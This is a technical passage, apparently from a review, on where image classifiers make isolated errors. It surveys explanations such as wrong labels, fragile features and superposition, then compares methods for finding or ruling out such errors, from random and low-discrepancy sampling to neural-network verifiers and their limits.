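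A network can also produce an isolated error by failing to memorise a small group of training examples. Sanyal and colleagues trained networks on points from circles of different sizes in a plane, where each circle was entirely red or entirely blue. Ordinary training classified every circle correctly but left very narrow margins around many of them. Training on adversarial examples gave the large circles wide margins, but the network misclassified whole small circles. A rare kind of cat may be like one of these small circles. During training it looks much like a labelling mistake, because in both cases the label differs from those of nearby examples.

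### Fragments that move from one training run to the next

Wrong labels can also disturb a network's predictions around correctly labelled pictures. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, trained versions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 after giving 20% of the training pictures wrong labels. The versions differed in a width parameter k, which sets the number of filters in each layer and is 64 in the standard network. The researchers plotted each network's predictions on 1,000 planes, each passing through three training pictures, and calculated the average number of connected patches per plane.

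The narrowest networks could not fit the training labels, and their maps were simple. The number of patches peaked sharply at a width of about k = 10, where a network was just large enough to fit most of the labels. At this width, maps through three correctly labelled cars broke up into scattered patches of other classes. There were fewer patches by k = 20, and the boundaries were smooth at k = 64. Networks trained without wrong labels had a smaller peak at about k = 7.

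Most of these patches were unnecessary for fitting the wrong labels, since the widest networks fitted almost all of the same labels with far fewer. Somepalli and colleagues also measured the distance from each mislabelled picture to the edge of its region in random directions. Beyond k = 10, this distance grew with network width, even as test error fell. The extra test errors near the critical size therefore came mainly from the unnecessary patches rather than from the bubbles around mislabelled pictures.

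Two networks of the critical size, trained from different random starting weights, had patches in different places. So a network's size helps predict how many patches it will have, but the training data don't determine where they are. Chance also affects networks of ordinary size. Separately trained copies of the standard ResNet-18 disagreed on about 16% of the points in such planes.

As with any cross-section, patches that look separate in the plane may connect outside it, and many of the points are blends of pictures with no correct label. The maps through three cars are the most convincing, because "frog" is almost certainly the wrong label for a blend of three cars, even if the blend may not clearly show a car.

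### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to change

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many adversarial examples arise because networks learn their data well. They argue that photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. Because training rewards accuracy, networks learn to use these patterns along with visible features such as ears and tails.

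Their definition is for two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and a feature f scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst allowed change δ to every input:

E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

For example, suppose a certain pattern of pixels is 0.01 brighter than average in every cat photograph and 0.01 darker in every dog photograph. A feature f that measures this brightness, scaled to be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, is useful because it predicts the label perfectly. It is not robust, because darkening the pattern by 0.02 in a cat photograph changes f from 1 to −1.

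Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features by building a training set that looks mislabelled. They chose a new class for each CIFAR-10 picture, changed the picture very slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a frog might now be labelled "ship". They then trained a second network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with their correct labels.

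When the researchers chose the new classes at random, the second network classified 63.3% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. In a stricter version, every class had a fixed replacement, so all frogs might be labeled as ships. A network that relied on the visible frog would then label real frogs as ships and fail the test, but the second network still scored 43.7%. If the slight changes had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the second could not have learned anything about real photographs from them.

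The researchers also tried removing the fragile features. They rebuilt each picture by starting from an unrelated one and adjusting it until it produced the same activations as the original in the last hidden layer of a network that resisted attacks. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a network with good accuracy even under attack, so the training data must be partly responsible for the vulnerability. Networks trained on different pictures can learn the same fragile features, which explains why they share errors, as networks trained on separate halves of MNIST did in 2013.

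### The dispute over bugs and features

Ilyas and colleagues describe a counterexample that Preetum Nakkiran produced in 2019. He constructed adversarial changes that did not carry over to other networks, and a network trained on pictures with these changes did not learn to classify ordinary ones. Some adversarial examples therefore don't use features that are useful elsewhere. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that fragile features are one sufficient cause of such examples. They also take the result as support for their explanation of why networks share errors, since the changes that did not transfer were also not useful for training.

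Gabriel Goh raised a separate concern that the slight changes might leak some visible features of the new class into the pictures. According to Ilyas and colleagues, he found that leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. Leakage can't easily explain the result of the stricter version, where the visible features point to the wrong class.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. A fragile feature can be added to almost any picture, and making it stronger should keep the answer wrong. Such errors lie close to most inputs in a predictable direction, but nothing about them suggests that they form isolated regions surrounded by correct answers. An adversarial bug might be isolated in this way, but calling an error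 a blind spot of the weights does not help predict where it is.

The fragile-feature account also fits well with the tilted boundaries described above. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes with Gaussian distributions and find that, for a given total variance, the learned classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in every direction. It becomes vulnerable by relying on directions in which the data hardly vary. Training may tilt the boundary towards such directions because they help predict the label.

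### Three features in two dimensions

A hidden layer with n units outputs n numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in n dimensions. If the network represents each feature as a direction in this space, at most n of those directions can be perpendicular to each other. The network can represent more than n features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works because most features are sparse (absent from most inputs), so overlapping features are seldom active together.

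The simplest symmetrical case has three features in two dimensions, 120° apart:

(1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of the layer's output with that feature's direction. Any two of these directions have a dot product of cos 120° = −1/2. Activating the first feature with strength 1 therefore gives readings of 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the network recovers the input perfectly.

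If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the first reading is

a₁ − (a₂ + a₃)/2

When all three features are fully active, every reading is zero and the layer has lost the information. Suppose the network detects the first feature whenever its reading is above 0.4. It still detects the feature when one other is fully active, because the reading is then 0.5, but misses it when both others are. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of inputs, both others are present in only 1 in 10,000 of the inputs that contain the first, so an ordinary test may not reveal the error.

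Superposition thus predicts that this error lies at a rare combination of overlapping features. But the error isn't isolated in the space of feature strengths, because it fills the corner where a₂ and a₃ are both large, out to the edge.

In a larger layer, many small overlaps can have the same effect. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, activating each of them with strength 0.1 shifts the target's reading by 1. The linear account of adversarial examples adds up small changes to pixels in the same way. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues used this sum over features to explain adversarial attacks on small networks, and found that networks with more superposition were more vulnerable.

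### Which way does the cause run?

Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended this work in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their small networks were trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Networks stored more features when the features were sparser in the training data. They trained 30 networks at different levels of sparsity and attacked each with changes 10% as long as an average input vector. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features were arranged in opposite pairs.

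That experiment tests whether superposition causes vulnerability, but it does not fully isolate superposition because changing sparsity also changes the inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should, if anything, make attacks harder, because an attack has fewer active units to work through.

They tested the opposite direction by training small networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. These networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained at the same sparsity. They were also often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so how the features are arranged probably matters as well as their number.

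In real image classifiers, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness reduces superposition. They used ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Nobody knows the full list of features in such networks, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rebuild a layer's output from a small number of active features. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

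They write that they can't think of another change that would have this effect. One possibility is that a robust network's outputs vary mainly in a few directions, which would make them easier to rebuild however much its features overlap. Even if the measure is sound, the experiment doesn't show that superposition makes ResNet18 vulnerable, because training against attacks could reduce both superposition and vulnerability without either causing the other.

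They also found more suggestive evidence in the last stage of ResNet18, where ordinary pictures activated 126 of the autoencoder's features on average and pictures altered by a strong multi-step attack activated 351. This is consistent with the attack working by activating many overlapping features. But pictures altered by a one-step attack activated only 128. The higher count could also have another explanation, since an autoencoder may need more features to describe any output unlike those it was trained on.

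Superposition can't be the only cause of adversarial examples. The linear digit classifiers in the 2013 study had no hidden layer to store features in, yet slight changes made them misclassify every digit. Superposition remains a plausible cause of particular errors in deep networks. Predicting where those errors are would require knowing which features overlap and which combinations of them are rare, and so far researchers can observe this directly only in small artificial networks.

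### How many directions does a class extend in?

In their account of exponential misalignment, Salvatore and colleagues study the set of pictures that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They call this set the class's perceptual manifold and measure its dimension mainly with the participation ratio described above.

To calculate it, they find the directions in which their sample pictures vary and the variance λ along each one. The ratio is

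(sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²)

Variances of 1, 1 and 0 give a ratio of 2, while variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.4. A second method estimates the dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours. It underestimates the dimension when samples are limited, but its estimate for a standard CIFAR-10 network's manifolds was still 500 or more, compared with about 20 for real pictures of a class.

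The pattern also holds for larger pictures. For CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, the ratio was above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528. It was about the same for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom", so a network can have a high ratio for a class without having learned anything about it.

Across the 18 CIFAR-10 networks mentioned above, the ratio was lower in the more robust ones and also varied a lot between classes. A network that classified 43% of test pictures correctly under strong attacks had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class. In a network that classified 71% correctly, the ratios for deer, dogs and horses were between 80 and 140, and some samples of these classes looked recognisable. In most other cases the samples looked like noise.

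Salvatore and colleagues explain the link with a simple model in which the manifold is a randomly positioned ellipsoid of dimension d. When d is small, the expected squared distance from a random picture of D values to the ellipsoid is roughly (D − d)/6. This distance falls as d increases, from about 500 to about 50 for CIFAR-10. But the attacks change each pixel value by at most 8/255, which gives a squared length of at most about 3. Even at the smallest expected distance, the ellipsoid is about four times as far away as such an attack can reach. High dimension alone does not bring a class close enough, so the manifold's size and shape must contribute too.

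"Dimension" is also a loose term here. The network's confidence changes continuously, so any picture above 90% is surrounded by a small ball of other pictures above 90%. That ball has the full 3,072 dimensions, even for the most robust network. The participation ratio measures only how evenly the samples spread out, and part of that spread may be left over from the starting noise, as explained above.

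The account implies that nearly every picture is close to every class, so it doesn't predict where any particular error will occur.

### Which explanations can be true together?

Most of these explanations can be true together because they concern different things. A high participation ratio describes the shape of a class region without identifying what gave it that shape, so it is compatible with all the other explanations. Fragile features are patterns in the data, and superposition is a way of storing whatever the network has learned, so a network could learn a fragile feature and store it in superposition.

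The two explanations differ about what an adversarial change adds to a picture. It may add a faint pattern that occurs in real photographs of the wrong class, or a set of unrelated features whose overlaps produce a false reading. The relabelling experiment favours the first explanation, because a false reading that depended on how one network stores its features should not help another network classify new photographs. Gorton and Lewis reply that the interfering features are themselves useful on ordinary pictures, so a second network could learn from them. This would work only if the two networks' features overlapped in similar ways, which is possible for networks trained on similar data.

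Wrong labels can add to these errors but can't account for all of them. A mislabelled digit in one half of MNIST does not explain an error in a network trained on the other half. Wrong labels are still the most natural source of an isolated region, because fitting one can make a network wrong at one point and right all around it. If a wrong label caused a particular error, correcting the label and retraining should remove the error. If the error moves whenever the network is retrained on the same data, it is more like the fragments that Somepalli and colleagues found, and inspecting the training set is unlikely to reveal why it appeared where it did.

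## How are the regions found, and can a search show that none is left?

Methods for finding errors differ mainly in what they require. Sampling requires only a way to check the network's answers. Guided search also needs a score that gets worse as the search approaches an error. Grouping starts from errors that other methods have already found. Proof usually requires the network's weights and a written definition of a correct answer, but only proof can show that no errors are left.

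### Random sampling

The simplest search draws inputs at random and checks the network's answer to each. If a region of errors has probability p, then n independent samples hit it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a scene has three parameters, each from 0 to 1, and the errors fill a small cube with sides of 0.05. Its volume is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or one part in 8,000, and 1,000 random samples hit it with a probability of about 12%. To raise this to 95%, (1 − p)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, which takes about ln(20)/p samples. Since ln(20) is almost exactly 3, this gives a simple rule:

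n = 3/p

For the small cube, n is 24,000.

If n random samples contain no errors, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. After 24,000 samples without an error, that limit is 0.0125%. A cube-shaped error region with sides of 0.025 would produce an error rate one-eighth as high, and 24,000 random samples would have only a 31% chance of hitting it at least once.

A few isolated errors in a sparse sample suggest that there are more. If the space contained 100 separate cubes with sides of 0.05, 1,000 samples would hit about 12 of them. About eight such cubes would produce one hit on average, which fits the earlier evidence that Inception-v3 had other errors besides the isolated one found in the 2017 braking study.

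The number of samples needed rises steeply with the number of parameters. A region with sides of 0.05 in a six-parameter space, like the one for object poses, has a volume of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. Under the rule, the search would then need 192 million samples, which would take more than seven months at ten pictures a second. The probability p also depends on how the samples are drawn. As with the object poses, the share of the parameter space that a region fills is not the same as the share of road scenes that fall in it.

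### Spreading the samples evenly

Random samples form clumps and leave gaps, which more even patterns can avoid. Dreossi and colleagues measure evenness by discrepancy. For a set X of m points in a unit cube, it is

D(X) = the largest value, over all boxes B, of | (points in B)/m − volume of B |

If a box contains no samples, this difference equals the volume of the box. An empty box therefore can't have a volume greater than D(X), so a low discrepancy guarantees that every large box contains a sample. However, D(X) is never below 1/m, because a tiny box around a single sample contains 1/m of the points and has almost no volume. So using discrepancy to guarantee a sample in every box with a volume of 0.000125 takes at least 8,000 samples.

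A regular grid of 20 × 20 × 20 points also has 8,000 samples, and it hits every cube with sides of 0.05 that is aligned with the axes. Random sampling needs three times as many samples for a 95% chance of hitting a given cube of that kind. But the grid tries only 20 values of each parameter, so a slab of errors 0.04 thick could fill 4% of the space and lie undetected between two layers of the grid. A thousand random samples would almost certainly hit that slab.

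Low-discrepancy sequences spread points evenly without repeating the same few values. To get a Halton sequence, one writes the number of each sample in a prime base, reverses its digits and puts them after the point. In base 2, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 10, 11 and 100, which become 0.1, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.001, or 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8. Each new value falls into a gap between earlier ones. A second parameter can use base 3 and a third base 5. A lattice sequence places sample i out of m at

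(i/m, {iα}, {iβ})

where α and β are irrational numbers and the curly brackets mean the fractional part. One has to choose m in advance for a lattice, whereas a Halton sequence can stop or continue at any point. This is convenient when nobody knows how fine the search has to be.

In the cow-detection experiment described earlier, the Halton samples included the isolated error and the grid did not. One error is too little evidence to conclude that Halton sequences are better at finding isolated regions. If a region is much smaller than the gaps between samples, any even pattern has about the same average chance of hitting it as random sampling does. The 3/p rule also doesn't give a confidence level for Halton or grid samples, because their points follow a fixed pattern.

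An annual competition for neural-network verifiers provides a practical test of even sampling. Each tool receives a network and a property, and must either prove that the property holds or find a counterexample, an input that violates it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes results for SobolBox, which samples the allowed inputs using another low-discrepancy sequence. SobolBox then uses an optimiser to make the most extreme outputs more extreme, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls this verdict "high-confidence but unsound", meaning that it can be wrong.

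The organisers accepted 1,122 of SobolBox's verdicts that a property held. They counted 55 of its results as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with at most 5 for any other tool. When they also accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to a millionth, SobolBox's accepted verdicts fell to 740 and its wrong results rose to 437, because 382 verdicts changed from right to wrong. Whether those borderline cases are real violations is debatable, but extensive sampling had not settled them.

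### Following a score towards an error

Guided search uses each result to choose the next input. If the network's gradients are available, the usual method is projected gradient descent, a multi-step attack. It starts near a correctly classified picture, and whenever a step leaves the allowed range of changes, it moves the picture back to the nearest allowed point. It then repeats the process from other random starting points. One set of problems in the 2025 competition excluded pictures for which this method found an error. Its organisers used up to 100,000 steps per picture, in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each.

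Gradient search works well when the score slopes towards an error from far away, as it does near a flat decision boundary. An isolated error may have no such slope around it. In the one-input network built by hand earlier, the score is 1 outside the interval from 0.50 to 0.52, so the gradient there is zero and the search doesn't move. It can reach the error, which has length 0.01, only if it starts inside that interval. In the three-input version, even with gradient search, only about one random starting point in 750,000 leads to the error, compared with one random point in 6 million that lands in it directly.

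To test verifiers, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to contain errors that gradient search misses (*SoundnessBench*). For half of the examples in a synthetic dataset, they chose a random small change to the input and a random wrong label for the altered version. They then trained each network to give the wrong label at exactly that altered input and, at the same time, to resist gradient attacks everywhere else nearby.

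The two objectives conflict, so the researchers adjusted the training to achieve both. They limited how far the wrong class could outscore the correct one, because a larger lead made the planted error easier for attacks to find. They also trained on the attacks from several recent rounds, because defending against a new attack often undid the defence against earlier ones. Finally, they ran a stronger attack and discarded every planted error it found, which left 206 in 26 networks.

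The experiment shows that a trained network can contain errors that a strong gradient attack misses, so a failed attack is weak evidence that no errors exist. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such errors, because these networks were trained to have them. An attack can also miss an error that isn't isolated, since the error only has to be hard to reach by following the gradient.

### Searching the whole system

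Falsification looks for a run in which a system violates a stated requirement. It can treat the system as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. Dreossi and colleagues required that the car in their simulated braking system never hit the obstacle ahead, and searched in four steps:

1. They simulated the system with a perfect image classifier and again with one that was always wrong, for many starting speeds and distances.
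2. They kept the combinations in which the car was safe with the perfect classifier and crashed with the other, since only there could a misclassification cause a collision.
3. They looked for pictures matching these combinations that the real classifier got wrong.
4. They ran the whole system with those pictures, using a program called Breach to calculate how close each run came to violating the requirement.

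The score for a run was essentially the smallest distance to the obstacle, with a negative value for a collision. The system scored −23.86 in a run that started at 27 miles an hour, 45 metres from the obstacle, when AlexNet missed a car in the middle of the road. The score was 9.09 when the car was moved to the right, where AlexNet detected it. The isolated error of Inception-v3 was harmless in this system because it corresponded to a distance of 4.88 metres, and the brake used the classifier only beyond 30 metres.

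The second step saves a great deal of work because the search can skip pictures that can't affect safety. But the score gives little help in finding an isolated misclassification. In the example above, the brake reacts to whether the classifier detects a car, so the score drops from 9.09 to −23.86 when the label changes, with no gradual decline beforehand to guide the search. The third step therefore still relies on evenly spread samples. The method also can't find errors in scenes that the simulator doesn't draw.

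### Collecting different kinds of failure

A search that only looks for the worst score may repeatedly find the same kind of failure. Illumination search looks for failures with many different features. Zohdinasab (2024), in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, presents a version for neural networks called DeepHyperion-CS. A person first chooses a few measurable features, such as the boldness and slant of a handwritten digit. These features form the axes of a map divided into cells. The program alters existing inputs, measures the features of each result and places it in the matching cell. It keeps the inputs that cause a failure or come closest to one, and is more likely to alter inputs that have already led to new parts of the map.

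Zohdinasab reports that DeepHyperion-CS was better than earlier tools at finding failures with very different features. But if each cell of its map shows only the worst input, a lone failure and a broad cluster can look alike. Telling them apart requires many more inputs from the same cell. Her second tool, DeepAtash, could supply these because it searches for varied failures with features the user specifies. Each test of a driving system needs a slow simulation, so a later version for these systems uses a faster model to predict the outcome and avoid many of the simulations.

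Both tools need a model of the input that the program can alter, and experts to define the features. A third tool, DeepTheia, takes the features from a trained neural network and alters the pictures with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. Zohdinasab tested it on handwritten digits and real-world photographs. Generative models can produce scenes that no hand-built simulator covers, but they make it harder to know the correct answer. For example, if an altered picture of a 4 now looks like a 9, a classifier that changes its answer to 9 is correct.

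### Grouping errors that have already turned up

Once a test has produced hundreds of errors, an algorithm can sort them into groups that may share a cause. *Fibres of Failure* (Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson, 2018) uses Mapper, an algorithm that turns a set of data points into a graph. Mapper calculates one or more numbers for each point, such as the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It divides the range of each number into overlapping intervals and uses them to sort the points into bins, so a point in an overlap goes into more than one bin. Within each bin, it clusters nearby points. Each cluster becomes a node of the graph, and two nodes are linked if they share a point. Because the bins depend on the network's error, the errors and the correct answers mostly fall in different parts of the graph. A second algorithm then picks out groups of tightly linked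 nodes.

Carlsson and colleagues tested the method on a digit classifier that correctly classified 99.05% of the MNIST test images. When they flipped a random 25% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 40.45%. They combined the clean and noisy images and measured the distance between images by comparing 9,472 of the network's activations. They kept only groups with at least 15 images and an accuracy below 99.05%. Each of five runs produced 37 to 41 such groups, which together contained about 62% of the noisy images used.

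They then trained simple classifiers to recognise the groups. Whenever a new picture seemed to belong to one, they replaced the network's answer with that group's true digit. Accuracy on new noisy pictures rose from 41.14% to 60.47%. This shows that many of the errors followed a pattern, but it probably overstates how well the correction would work on new digits. The groups came from clean and noisy copies of 10,000 digits, and the new pictures were the same digits with different noise. The correction also used noisy examples with their true labels, whereas the original network had been trained only on clean ones. A comparison with a network trained on noisy digits would have been fairer.

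The method can't identify a group unless it has plenty of errors to work with. An isolated region that a test hits once or twice falls below the minimum of 15 pictures, so the algorithm discards it. Grouping is more useful for broad clusters, such as AlexNet's missed cars in the middle of the road. (Whether people can understand what the groups have in common is a separate question.)

### From samples to a proof

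Samples can prove that no errors are left if one also knows how steep the network's score can get. In the hand-built network with one input, the score changes by at most 200 times the change in the input, so if the score at some point is 1, it stays above zero within 0.005 on either side. One hundred evenly spaced samples, each with a score of 1, would have proved that the whole range from 0 to 1 was free of errors. In this network the samples at 0.505 and 0.515 both score zero, so this check can't miss the errors between them.

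Such a proof would take a million samples with three parameters, assuming the same limit on how much the score changes when every parameter moves by up to a given amount. For large networks, the known limits on how steeply the score can change are usually far too loose for this to work, as was the product of AlexNet's layer bounds. Verifiers get much tighter limits by calculating with the weights themselves.

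### How a verifier splits a network into cases

Each ReLU unit is either off (with an output of zero) or on. If every unit's state is fixed, the network becomes a linear function, and its lowest value over a box of inputs is easy to find. A verifier can therefore split a hard problem into many easy ones.

The hand-built network has three ReLU units, and its score is

1 − 200 [ relu(x − 0.50) − 2 relu(x − 0.51) + relu(x − 0.52) ]

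The verifier must prove that the score is above zero for every x from 0 to 1. It might first bound the score without splitting. Over this range, the three units output at most 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, and each can output 0. If the verifier takes the worst value of each unit separately, the bracket is at most 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the score is at least −195. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because no single x gives all of these worst values at once.

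The verifier then considers which units are on:

- None are on when x is at most 0.50. The score is 1, so the property holds.
- Only the first is on between 0.50 and 0.51. The score is 1 − 200(x − 0.50), which falls to −1 at 0.51.
- The first two are on between 0.51 and 0.52. The score is 1 − 200(0.52 − x), which rises from −1 back to 1.
- All three are on above 0.52. The score is 1, so the property holds.

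Three units have eight combinations of states, but the other four are impossible, since the second unit can't be on while the first is off. The verifier could stop at the second case, where x = 0.51 is a counterexample. It would find the error even if the dip were a thousand times narrower, because the number of cases depends on the units, not on the width of the region.

The difficulty is the number of units. With 300 of them there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. Verifiers reduce the number in two ways. Many units stay on or off throughout the box of inputs and need no splitting. For the rest, a verifier can replace the bent ReLU function with straight lines. If a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

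αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. Passing such lines through the layers gives upper and lower bounds on the network's output. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025, adjusts its bounds to make them as tight as possible. If the result is still inconclusive, it splits the problem and calculates new bounds for each part, discarding any part that it has proved safe. This process is called branch and bound.

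Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, for the same reason as in the search for glitches in tree ensembles. One set of competition problems consists of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, built from logical formulas with up to 100 variables. Each network has an input that violates the property only if some assignment of true and false values satisfies its formula.

### What verifiers can handle

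The standard early test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs describing the aircraft, five outputs and 300 ReLU units in six layers. Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks, which make 186 problems. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2025 competition, each tool had 116 seconds per problem.

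α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 problems in that year's main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but size alone is a poor measure of difficulty. Some of the largest networks had only two or five inputs that could vary. The vision transformers, which classify pictures, had two or three layers, fewer than 80,000 parameters and an accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10. Language models have billions of parameters, so proofs about them are a long way beyond these results.

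*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen ranked tools, up from seven a year earlier. α,β-CROWN came first again, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT.

For showing that no isolated region is left, the share of the input space a proof covers matters more than the size of the network. Most image problems in the 2025 competition concern small changes to one picture. In the vision-transformer problems, each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 picture could change by at most 1/255. A box of this size takes up about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁸ of the input space, so covering the whole space with such proofs is infeasible. A proof for one box does not rule out an isolated region just outside it.

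Even when the changes are limited to a few meaningful parameters, each proof can cover only a small range. Another set of problems concerns a camera that moves by up to a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. Covering one metre of movement along a single line would take 50,000 such proofs. The designers of these problems gave each pixel the full range of values it takes during the movement. These ranges also allow pictures that the camera could never take, so a counterexample may not correspond to a real view.

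Proofs over an entire space exist for small control networks. In one set of problems, the task is to determine whether safety conditions hold everywhere in a bounded space with two to six dimensions, for networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Such a proof would rule out every isolated region, however small, that violates the conditions.

### Measuring the whole error set

A single counterexample shows that a property fails, but not how often. Splitting the input space into boxes can also bound the volume of the error set. The program uses a verifier to check whether a box is entirely correct or entirely wrong. If it is neither, the program cuts the box in half and checks each half. The total volume of the entirely wrong boxes is a lower limit on the volume of errors, and adding the undecided boxes gives an upper limit.

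For the hand-built network, ten rounds of halving produce boxes 1/1,024 wide. The network misclassifies every input in nine of them, and two are undecided, so the errors take up between 0.88% and 1.07% of the range. The true figure is 1%. The search takes fewer than 40 questions because the program never returns to a box it has settled. With more inputs, the edge of the error set crosses many more boxes, and the number of questions rises quickly.

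The error set can also be calculated exactly. For each combination of ReLU states, the inputs that violate a linear condition form a convex piece with flat sides, and the error set is the union of these pieces. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, can construct the complete set of counterexamples when an exact analysis is feasible. With that set, one could prove that a region is isolated, which no search can do, by following each piece to the pieces it touches and checking that none of them reaches the edge of the input space. In the hand-built network, the wrong inputs form two pieces, from 0.505 to 0.51 and from 0.51 to 0.515. They meet at 0.51 and neither reaches 0 or 1, so the region is isolated.

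The same calculation also works on a line or plane through the input space, where it requires much less computation. The resulting plot has no gaps between samples, so even a very narrow patch of errors appears. But like any cross-section, it can't prove that a patch is isolated.

### Why "looks like a car" is not a specification

A proof needs a formula for the allowed inputs and another for the acceptable outputs. Both can be written for ACAS Xu, because its inputs are quantities such as distances and speeds. But no one has a formula that separates pictures of cars from all other pictures. If one existed, engineers could use it instead of the network. Dreossi and colleagues describe the verification of machine-learning components as "somewhat ill-posed", partly because researchers don't agree on a formal definition of correctness.

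Researchers lack a definition of which pictures show a car, so they usually use a condition they can write down instead. The most common one requires the network to give the same label to every picture within a small distance of a correctly labelled one, but this condition doesn't cover most pictures of cars.

A generative network can provide a broader condition to verify. In one set of 2025 problems, a generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance for every input in a small range. The problem has only five inputs, however large the picture is. But such a proof shows only that the two networks are consistent with each other, because the property also holds if the generator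 draws the vehicle at the wrong distance and the second network makes a matching error.

For text, one set of problems uses medical questions and questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. Its designers wrote several variants of each sentence, converted them into points in a 30-dimensional space, and drew the smallest box containing those points. The task is to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a paraphrase that the designers didn't think of may lie outside it.

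The specification language has also limited which properties researchers can check. A search for glitches compares a network's outputs for three inputs, so it must apply the same network three times. Ladner and colleagues note that the competition's original format couldn't express properties like this. The version introduced in 2026 allows several networks in one specification.

### When a proof is wrong

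A verifier may itself contain bugs. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou appeared to prove every vision-transformer problem, but the organisers later traced this to a fault in how it used another program. No tool had found a counterexample to any of these problems, so nothing in the results contradicted the false proofs. Zhou and colleagues planted their hidden errors to catch such faults, and found bugs in three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

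Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while computers round the result of each step. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one type of hardware but satisfied it on another. A very shallow region of errors might therefore exist on one machine and not on another. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to lie strictly within the allowed inputs. A tool still got full points if its counterexample's output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, but the organisers didn't use such a counterexample to reject another tool's proof. They acknowledge that these rules make the results reproducible but don't settle which borderline cases are real.

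The table compares the methods, assuming that the answers they check have a clear correct value.

| Method | What it can find | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Errors that are common under the chosen distribution | An error rate above 3/n, with 95% confidence, after n samples without an error |
| Grid or low-discrepancy sampling | Regions wider than the gaps between samples | Correct answers throughout any box too large to fit between the samples prove that the box isn't entirely wrong, but smaller regions remain possible |
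| Gradient search | Errors that the score slopes towards | Nothing |
| Falsification | Misclassifications that make a simulated system fail | Nothing |
| Illumination search | Failures with many different features | Nothing |
| Grouping | Patterns among errors already found | Nothing |
| Exact plot on a plane | Every error on that plane | Any error on that plane |
| Verifier | A violation of a written property | Any violation within the specified inputs, if the verifier finishes and is sound |
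| Exact construction of the error set | Every violation, including its volume and whether it is isolated | Any violation outside the constructed set |

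## Why is it hard to explain a particular region?

Even an exact map of an error region does not explain why the network is wrong there. In tests of a self-driving car from the company Motional, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed that the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after researchers removed it. The car may instead have been responding to a stopped vehicle that was not there, because a display connected to its planning network showed a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle". Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) described this work in a preprint, and *Nature* published the study in September 2026 as *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*.

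Someone who asks why the car stopped could want to know which numbers inside the network led to the stop. They could also want to know which training examples were responsible, so that removing or correcting them would have let the car drive on. Or they could want a description that predicts further errors, such as a list of the kinds of places where the car will stop for no reason. The display showed only part of the network's computation.

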